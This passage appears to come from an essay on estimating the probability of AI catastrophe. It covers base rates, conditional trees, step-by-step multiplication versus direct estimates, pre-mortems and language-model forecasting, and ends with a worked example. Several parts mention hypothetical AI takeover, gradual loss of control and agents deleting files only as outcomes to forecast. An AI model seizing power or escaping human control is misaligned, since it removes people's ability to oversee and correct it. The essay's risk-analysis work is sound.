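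Forecasters can answer the same question using several different sets of categories. If the estimate moves from 7% to 19%, it depends heavily on the categories. This works better than giving a range instead of a single number, which doesn't solve the problem. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people gave lower and upper probabilities, and these still depended on the categories.

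### Base rates

Forecasters can start from a base rate, which shifts their attention from the story to the record of similar cases. For example, someone who has read a gripping account of an international AI treaty could first ask how often rival powers have agreed to inspect each other's most valuable technology. Mellers and colleagues gave volunteers training in probability that included the use of base rates, and it helped them slightly.

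AI catastrophe has no obvious set of comparable cases. One simple rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of something that has never happened. After n cases without a catastrophe, it gives the next case a chance of 1 / (n + 2), and it gives a chance of m / (n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m cases will bring a catastrophe. The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as a case:

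| Comparable cases | Record | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier world-changing technologies | None of 20 caused extinction | 4.5% from AI |
| Years of AI research | None of 70 brought catastrophe | 51% by 2100 |
| Years that humans have existed | None of 300,000 brought extinction | 0.025% by 2100 |

None of these is a serious forecast. The figure of 20 technologies is a guess, AI systems in 1960 were very different from today's, and the last row covers every cause of extinction. But each row looks like a neutral starting point on its own. People may also choose a set of cases because it comes to mind easily, so the base rate can have the same bias it was meant to correct.

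Base rates are more useful for the parts of an AI forecast that have good records, such as how long new technologies take to spread or how often companies miss deadlines. Even these base rates can mislead if conditions have changed. For example, some forecasters used a base rate of 30% a year for improvements in algorithms, but the real figure was much higher.

### Probabilities that add up

Checking whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100% reveals errors that a forecaster can't see in any single estimate, as it did in Tetlock's exercise. If the total is too high, finding the cause is better than shrinking every estimate in proportion, which can leave those for vivid outcomes too high.

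One likely cause is counting the same future twice. For example, a forecaster may give 4% to AI systems seizing power and 4% to a catastrophic war, while imagining that AI systems would seize power in half of those wars. The chance of either is then 6%, not 8%.

### Conditional trees

A conditional tree connects a distant outcome to nearer events that would change the forecaster's mind about it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system will cause a disaster costing thousands of lives by 2030. They would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12% if that happened and 4% if it didn't. Their overall estimate should then be:

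0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 4% = 6.4%

If the forecaster had said 15% when asked directly, at least one of the figures is wrong. Writing the tree in advance also helps when a real incident happens. If they had decided that a disaster would raise their estimate to 12%, but say 40% after watching the news, they should ask what they have learned that they hadn't allowed for.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and produced 75 questions whose answers would change their views of AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their own forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the conditional-tree questions that would resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

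The measure of informativeness relied on the superforecasters' own expectations, so it doesn't show that the trees made anyone more accurate or less swayed by vivid stories. The trees also consist of conditional questions, and two forecasters may imagine the same condition differently.

### Multiplying many steps

People tend to judge how likely a story is by its least likely step, so multiplying the probabilities of all the steps should lower an inflated estimate. In 2021, Carlsmith divided the path to AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, estimated the probability of each given the ones before, and multiplied them to get about 5%. He later raised this estimate to about 10%.

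*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, contains a rare comparison of this method with a direct estimate. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step, if AI as capable as people is invented | Everyone | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97% | 95% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 73% | 76% |
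| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 63% | 69% |
| It gains the power to do a lot of damage | 85% | 86% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 57% | 76% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87% | 91% |
| All six steps multiplied | 19% | 30% |
| Direct estimate of the same risk | 23% | 39% |

The direct estimates were higher, as one would expect if the whole story feels more likely than its parts allow. But the survey can't establish which estimate is more accurate, and its respondents chose to take part. Splitting the estimate into steps does show where the two groups disagree. Replacing only the fifth figure, 57%, with the experts' 76% would raise the overall result from 19% to about 25%.

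Critics think that breaking a scenario into steps and multiplying their probabilities makes estimates too low. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and gives three reasons. When people estimate a later step, they don't fully account for the earlier steps having happened. They also leave out other routes to the same outcome, and they are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. His best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each about a 50% chance, and got 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but small underestimates at each step can compound into a large one. If six steps each have a 95% chance, the outcome has a 74% chance, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% will get 26%.

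The survey addresses only part of this criticism. Its respondents gave one step 97%, so they weren't avoiding high numbers altogether. But the model still has a single path and counts every departure from it as no catastrophe. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, so its product covers only the risk from AI that is out of control.

The essay's own best estimate was 1.6%, much lower than 19%. Its author argued that people are uncertain about each step, sometimes by a factor of ten or more, and that one very unlikely step is enough to make the whole path unlikely. For example, a catastrophe might require three independent steps, each equally likely to have a 90% chance or a 10% chance of happening. The chance of catastrophe is 73% if all three steps are likely and at most about 8% otherwise, so the risk is low in seven cases out of eight. But the average over all the cases is still 0.5 × 0.5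 × 0.5, or 12.5%, and someone who has to act without knowing which case is real should use the average.

The argument therefore supports the view that AI risk may be either low or very high better than it supports 1.6% as the right number to act on. The author also recommended spending more on finding out which of the two it is. The most useful way to correct for ease of imagining is probably to make both a direct estimate and a step-by-step one. If the direct estimate is higher, the forecaster can look for a route that the steps leave out. If they can't find one, the ease of imagining the scenario has probably inflated the direct estimate.

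### Using imagination as a corrective

A pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, asks a team to assume that its plan has already failed and to explain why. This should help when people are overconfident because they can easily picture the plan working. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, people evaluated a flu epidemic plan, and a pre-mortem lowered their confidence more than listing the plan's pros and cons did.

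Lowering people's confidence improves their forecasts only if they were overconfident. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a plan has failed, which on Derek Koehler's account raises their estimate of the chance of failure whether or not they find a real weakness. An AI company could use a pre-mortem to find gaps in its safety plan, but shouldn't treat the team's increased pessimism afterwards as evidence of how likely the plan is to fail. A forecaster who already expects catastrophe could do the equivalent exercise by assuming that it is 2100 and AI has gone well, then explaining how.

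Imagination can also help people take in facts. *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception* (Sinclair et al., 2021) reports a 2020 test of this with 735 people. Some participants imagined a COVID scenario, then estimated the risk of meeting an infected person at local gatherings and saw the real figures. People who were surprised by the figures adjusted their views of the risk, and imagining the scenario beforehand strengthened this effect. The changes lasted at least one to three weeks.

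The method worked because local infection figures could correct estimates that were too high or too low. Nobody has such a figure for AI catastrophe, so a vivid scenario followed by one expert's guess could make that guess more persuasive. The method could be used more safely for questions with known answers, such as how often AI agents delete files by mistake.

### Language models as forecasters

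Forecasters can also ask a language model for a probability. Vivid stories may still influence the estimate, because the model learned from human writing, including science fiction, and its answers depend on the prompt.

Narrative prompts have had mixed results. Pham and Cunningham (2024) had ChatGPT write stories set in the future, in which characters looked back on events that happened after its training data ended. This predicted some outcomes, such as major Oscar winners, better than direct questions did. ChatGPT may simply have been more likely to give a definite answer in a story. But when Lu (2025) tested newer models on questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, narrative prompts gave less accurate probabilities than direct ones.

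In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on several models. Most made almost no difference to accuracy. Prompts that mentioned base rates helped slightly, while some others, especially those that encouraged formal Bayesian reasoning, made the forecasts worse.

These tests used much weaker models than those available in late 2026. They also measured accuracy on questions with known answers, so they can't show how a takeover story would affect a model's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe. Researchers could easily measure this effect, because a model can answer the same question hundreds of times in separate sessions without seeing its earlier answers. Half the sessions could include a takeover story and half a plain summary of the same facts. If the story raised the estimates, a forecaster using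 the model would know to keep such stories out of the prompt. People might react differently from the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100. The numbers here are invented.

Before reading any scenario, the forecasters write down what would count as a catastrophe and give a first estimate of 6%. That figure is a baseline for measuring how much later reading changes their estimate.

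Next, forecasters write about 60 words on each of three routes to a catastrophe: a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of control, and a pathogen designed with AI. They write the same amount on each of three routes to a good outcome: safety methods work, governments slow development in time, or AI cures diseases without gaining much power. They leave out any route they find silly and add "any other route" to each list. They also add a line for futures that are neither good nor catastrophic, because these are easy to forget.

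They then estimate the chance of catastrophe again, once as a percentage and once as odds, preferably with the same reference points for both, such as a coin toss and a death by lightning. They answer 8% the first time and "1 in 30", or about 3%, the second.

To check for coherence, the forecasters estimate each route to catastrophe separately. They give the three routes 4%, 4% and 2%, and all other routes 2%, for a total of 12%. They give outcomes without a catastrophe 95%, so the probabilities add up to 107%. They then notice that they counted some futures twice, as both a gradual loss of control and a sudden takeover. Removing the overlap lowers the total for catastrophe to 9%, and they reduce the figure for no catastrophe to 91%. Their conditional tree gives a 6.4% probability of catastrophe.

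Finally, the forecasters report a range of about 3% to 9%, along with their first estimate of 6% and the method behind each figure. Readers could not tell from a single number how much the answer depended on how the forecasters posed the question.

| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Estimating before reading scenarios | Reasonable but untested as a correction; the first answer may also hold back justified changes |
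| Explaining plausible rival outcomes | Tested in experiments, mostly about sport; it removed the effect of explaining one outcome |
| Writing equal amounts about each side | Only reasonable; it follows from support theory |
| Answering in two formats | Tests show that the format changes answers, but not that using two makes them more accurate |
| Checking that probabilities add up | Impossible totals prove an error; the check was part of training that slightly improved forecasts |
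| Reporting the spread | Only reasonable |

The baseline becomes useful when the forecaster later reads a scenario like *AI 2027* and feels that 15% is closer to the truth. Going from 6% to 15% nearly triples the odds. To justify that, the forecaster should be able to point to something in the scenario that they hadn't known or considered, and that is about three times as likely to be true if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.
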